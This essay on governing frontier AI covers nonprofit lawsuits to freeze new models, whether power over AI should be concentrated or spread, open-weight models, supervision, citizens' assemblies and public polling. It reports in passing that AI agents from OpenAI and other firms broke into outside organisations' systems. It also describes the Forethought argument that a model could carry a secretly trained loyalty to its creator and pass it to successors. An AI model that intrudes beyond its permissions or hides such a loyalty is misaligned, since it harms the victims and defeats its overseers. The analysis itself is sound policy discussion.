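On 12 November, four nonprofits, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division at once, asking a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair-competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. Like LASST, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work.

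Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, trying to build human-level or superhuman AI, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also allege a public nuisance.

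An order to stop would avoid the main weakness in the liability formula, because it would take effect before the loss and wouldn't depend on anyone's assets. It would also bind several rivals at once, so none would have to slow down alone. But only the hacking claim rests on acts that have already happened and that existing law forbids. The claims about self-improvement and human-level AI mostly concern future harm, and no statute plainly bans either practice. A judge may well decide that the industry-wide freeze the groups want is a job for the legislature. A narrower order, such as one forbidding tests of hacking agents on systems connected to the internet, would be easier to justify and enforce.

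The groups cite executives' warnings as evidence, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". A company will find it hard to call a disaster unforeseeable after its chief executive has publicly warned of one. But Amodei was talking about AI in general, so his estimate is weak evidence about any particular Anthropic model. If courts gave such remarks much weight, lawyers would tell executives to stop making them, and the public would lose one of its few sources of candid information.

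Neither the California suits nor a similar one in Florida appears to have produced a ruling on these claims by early December. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman in June under the state's consumer protection statute and common law, and in September asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. The suit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that summer and autumn.

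## Whether spreading power more widely would reduce the danger

Lawsuits and fines may make frontier companies more careful, but they leave the same few people in charge. Another remedy is to spread power more widely, so that no small group can endanger everyone. This could backfire, because anyone who gains the power to build AI can also misuse it.

### The case for few developers

A few developers are easier to watch than many. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments can focus on the five to ten biggest companies, because frontier AI needs huge, visible and expensive data centres. He adds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

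Agreements also need fewer signatures when there are fewer developers. In most models of AI races, adding competitors makes each one less careful.

Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for one to make a terrible mistake. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance per year of releasing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 23% with five developers and about 92% with fifty. Most of the fifty would have weaker models than the leaders, so the real difference would be smaller, but followers have recently been only months behind.

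A government may find it easier to inspect a few AI companies than many, but it still has to inspect them. OpenAI had only a handful of serious rivals in June 2026, yet no outside inspector was watching when its agents broke into an Australian government website.

### The case against

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that lets fatal doses through. If they all use the same model, the flaw has a 10% chance of affecting every hospital. If they divide evenly among ten unrelated models, flaws will still affect ten hospitals on average, but the chance of flaws affecting all 100 is one in ten billion. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and delayed surgeries.

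Having many developers is safer in the hospital example and more dangerous in the catastrophe example because the harm spreads differently. A bad prescription checker hurts only patients at hospitals that use it, so variety limits the damage. An engineered virus would also infect people who had never used the model that helped design it, so each extra developer adds to the danger. Variety also protects people less than the hospital example implies, since developers copy one another's methods and make similar mistakes. For example, agents from four frontier companies got into other organisations' systems in the same year.

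A bad leader is harder to contain than a bad model, because he can use his position to hold on to it. He can lobby for rules that suit his company, and use its best model to speed up its research before anyone else has access. His staff are one of the few checks on him. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and employees could use the same threat against a reckless chief executive. If AI did most of the research, the threat would be much weaker, and fewer people would be there to notice and report wrongdoing.

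### From control of AI to political power

Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate. Hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could remove the need for such cooperation, allowing whoever controls the AI to take control of a country.

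The simplest way to concentrate power is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one leader. A president could do this openly by claiming that drones must follow orders instantly, and later give them an order that soldiers would have refused.

A less visible way is to train a secret loyalty into a model. A chief executive or a senior engineer could make a model that behaves normally until it has a chance to help them. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might eventually install a model with that loyalty without knowing. A small group could also gain an advantage by having sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

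If several developers had equally good models, no one would have exclusive access to the best AI, and an army that bought from more than one of them would be less exposed to secret loyalties that one engineer had built into a model. But competition does little to stop a president who already commands the army and can buy obedient systems from any company willing to sell them. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and audits for secret loyalties.

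Nobody has staged a coup like this, and it would need AI that can do most of the work of soldiers or officials. The argument is still worrying because such a coup wouldn't require any malfunction. More obedient AI would have helped in most of the incidents of 2026, but it would make this kind of coup easier.

### Building, using and setting limits

Proposals to spread power over AI often confuse the ability to build models, the ability to use them, and the authority to set limits on them. Hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT but have no say in what OpenAI trains next. If another billionaire founds a frontier company, one more organisation can build models, without the public gaining any authority.

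Authority can also spread without the other two. The European Commission's AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, although it couldn't train one itself.

Publishing a model's weights gives people access to the model and makes it easier for them to build modified versions, but few of them could afford to train a successor from scratch. The developer also gives up its power to withdraw the model, and nobody else gains that power.

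### Open-weight models and stronger competition

One proposal is to encourage open-weight models and make it easier for new developers to compete, for example by giving them cheap access to computing power. A hospital running its own copy of a model could keep using it even if the developer raised its prices or a government ordered the developer to shut it down. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used them when closed models' safety filters blocked some of its work on the OpenAI break-in.

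Vincent and colleagues give two reasons why open models may fail to spread power. The best closed models may stay ahead, and people may need a lot of capital to profit from open ones. The need for capital is probably the more lasting problem, since running a large model takes expensive chips.

A developer can stop a dangerous open-weight model only before publishing it. After that, nobody can recall the copies, even if the developer's chief executive is dismissed. A cloud company could refuse to rent chips to a known criminal, but he could still run the model on his own machines.

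A company that keeps its weights private can see how customers use its model and close their accounts. But its records don't cover criminals who use other models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Anthropic's data about misuse of its models, warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being monitored.

There is now some evidence of the harm wider access can do. In November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described how attackers had been using AI agents since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found attackers combining software designed for testing an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European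 Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The phrase about resellers means that some attackers were using closed models through illegally resold access. The NCSC didn't publish how many attacks involved each kind of model, so its account can't show how many would have happened without open models. It does show that keeping weights private doesn't always stop criminals from using a model.

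The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers, but they were noisy, which made them easy to detect. The agency warned that future versions might be stealthier.

### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. The finding that ordinary precautions stop most attacks supports their case.

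Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, partly because a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email to a company's customers might be marketing or the start of a fraud, depending on who sends it and why. The email provider is better placed to stop a fraud because it can see a million identical messages going out from a new account.

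They also think restriction makes society fragile. Restriction is hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of matching any given ability keeps falling. If a government relies on restriction and a model leaks anyway, people will be unprepared for it. Restriction also reduces competition and leaves everyone depending on the same few models.

Software security gives them some support. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Yet he also said there could be an "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In an assessment of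 the years to 2027, the NCSC had likewise judged that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

But attackers and defenders don't benefit equally quickly. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If an attacker's agent crashes a server by mistake, the attacker can try another victim, but the same mistake by a defender's agent may shut down a hospital.

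Cheap AI attacks are also a problem even if most of them fail, because attackers can launch so many. If good practice stops 95% of attempts, 1,000 attempts lead to 50 break-ins, and 10,000 lead to 500. Many organisations don't follow good practice. A small town's water company, for example, may have nobody to install patches.

The threat may also grow faster than defences do. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December, told all organisations to reconsider their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw. If open-weight models stay about six or seven months behind in hacking, anyone could download a model this capable by mid-2027.

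Resilience works less well against biological weapons. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, but almost eleven months passed between the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome and the first authorisation of a vaccine that had completed large-scale trials. Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends on AI remaining a normal technology. In a 2025 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, written with forecasters who expect much faster progress, they agreed that AI able to do essentially everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon.

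A government can use restrictions to gain time to build resilience. When a closed model becomes able to find a new class of software flaws, its developer can give the model to the people who maintain important software several months before open models catch up. This would work for hacking because the maintainers can fix the flaws in those months. A few months would be far too short to prepare for a model that could help design a pandemic, so the case for keeping the dangerous knowledge out of open models altogether is much stronger.

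### A public or allied project

A second proposal would move frontier training out of private hands. Belfield suggests a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the companies carry out the biggest training runs together at highly secure sites. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Countries and companies would join because members would get the advanced chips.

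In 2024, he thought that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 did, and that its data centre would need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Only technology giants or governments could pay for that. He thinks a project shared by several democracies would be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. He concedes that his case for a shared project would be much weaker if better methods made frontier training cheap.

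The voting rules would determine who could stop a dangerous system. If each member government could veto a training run, the most cautious one could stop it. If votes were allocated according to money or chips, the United States would probably decide alone. The governments could dismiss the project's director and could themselves be voted out, but people in non-member countries would have no vote.

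The project's biggest weakness is that it would replace several competing developers with one. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a merger would probably concentrate power considerably, but that its effects on racing and security were unclear. Including allies would reduce the danger from concentrated power, because officials from several countries would have to overlook or join a plot. But China might well respond by speeding up its own project, and Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades.

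### Few private developers under binding supervision

Belfield's plan for national regulation could start much sooner. It keeps the existing companies and adds four kinds of control that would become stricter as AI became more capable.

1. A company tells the government about a frontier training run in advance, and later has to show that the run is acceptably safe before starting it.
2. It protects the model's weights against theft. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.
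3. Large data centres report how their chips are being used. An auditor might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that is busy with a secret training run would answer late.
4. Independent testers examine the finished model, and a regulator decides whether the company may release it.

A company that refused would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield would later add an international agency to inspect national systems and a treaty denying advanced chips to countries without a certified system.

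This plan spreads authority over AI models but not the ability to build them. Either the regulator or the company could stop a model, and the regulator could do so before training. That matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. Elected politicians could replace the head of the regulator, while directors or controlling shareholders could still replace the company's chief executive. But Belfield assumed that a few companies would each do only one or two frontier training runs a year. Companies now release new models every few months, so a regulator would need enough staff to decide quickly.

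More seriously, the supervisor could itself be reckless. Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that President Trump threatened the frontier companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, then attended the signing of the White House accord and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force that manages relations with them. A government with this much leverage over the companies can punish them for being cautious as easily as for being careless.

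Fixed terms for regulators, published reasons and a right of appeal would make that harder. The law could also let either the company or the regulator stop a model, but let neither force the other to approve one.

### Assemblies and bargaining over data

Other critics want the public to take part directly. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that a few private firms are in effect writing a new constitution for American life without citizens' input. Austin wants any system of governance to be representative, transparent and accountable.

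One method is a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that hears evidence and makes recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the constitution. The government held a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted for the change. The assembly's members didn't need to win an election, which is partly why they could reach a decision on a question that politicians had avoided for years.

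Anthropic tried a much more limited version in 2023. It worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans which rules an AI system should follow, then trained an experimental model on the results. The participants influenced the rules, but Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

An assembly that meets on five weekends could decide how much risk the public will accept in exchange for faster medical research, and leave a regulator to apply that limit. It would be too slow to decide whether to stop a model due out within days. The assembly would have real authority only if a law required the regulator to follow its decision, or at least to hold a vote on it. Nobody could vote its members out, but they would serve only until their work was finished.

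Bargaining over the data they supply would give people influence over AI companies. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, patients and other groups let trusted organisations negotiate with these companies on their behalf. Besides payment, the organisations could demand regular reports or forbid certain uses. Patients might let a company use their scans to train AI for diagnosis, but not for setting insurance prices.

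The members could replace their negotiators if the organisation's rules let them, but they could not remove anyone at the AI company. They also could not stop an existing model, which has already learned from their work. They could make the next model worse or more expensive if enough of them withheld their data and the company couldn't find similar data elsewhere, so patients with rare scans have much more leverage than people who write ordinary web pages.

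Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would work, given AI companies' political influence. But their plan asks governments to protect the bargaining groups from antitrust law, and the companies could use the same influence to prevent that.

| Proposal | Who could stop a dangerous system | Who could remove the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and more competition | The developer until publication, then nobody | The developer's directors or controlling owners |
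| Allied public project | Member governments, depending on the voting rules | Member governments, and their voters indirectly |
| Few private developers under supervision | The regulator or the company | Politicians for the regulator, directors or owners for the company |
| Citizens' assembly | A regulator bound by its decisions | Nobody, but members serve only briefly |
| Bargaining over data | Nobody, though suppliers could hinder the next model | Members, for their own negotiators only |

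Binding supervision is the only one of these options that lets an outsider stop a model before it is trained and also keeps several developers who can check on one another. An assembly could strengthen it by setting the limits that the regulator enforces. Open-weight models could still fit this system if the regulator tested them before publication, because no one can stop them afterward.

### What the American public wants

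Recent polls show strong support for outside limits on AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported requiring companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had not so much or none.

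Quinnipiac also offered four options on what American companies should do. Of those polled, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose to slow down. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

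Another September survey had similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults called the pace of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

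Answers about China seem to depend on the wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China "extremely" or "very" important. Neither result shows how many people would give up the lead for more safety.

The poll that came closest to asking who should decide had a sponsor with a stake in the issue. Pollsters surveyed 1,502 registered voters in September for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that both Democrats and Republicans thought the American public should decide the future of AI, and not "billionaires in Silicon Valley". Few people would choose the billionaires in that comparison, so a more useful question would ask people to choose between company boards,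 a federal agency, Congress and a citizens' assembly.

People can also want the government to act without trusting the people who run it. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that few people thought either party was better on the issue. The public might therefore prefer an independent regulator or an assembly to giving the president more power, but the pollsters didn't ask about this.

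Voters could remove politicians who ignore their views on AI, but they may not care enough to do it. In the poll for Bores's group, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about.
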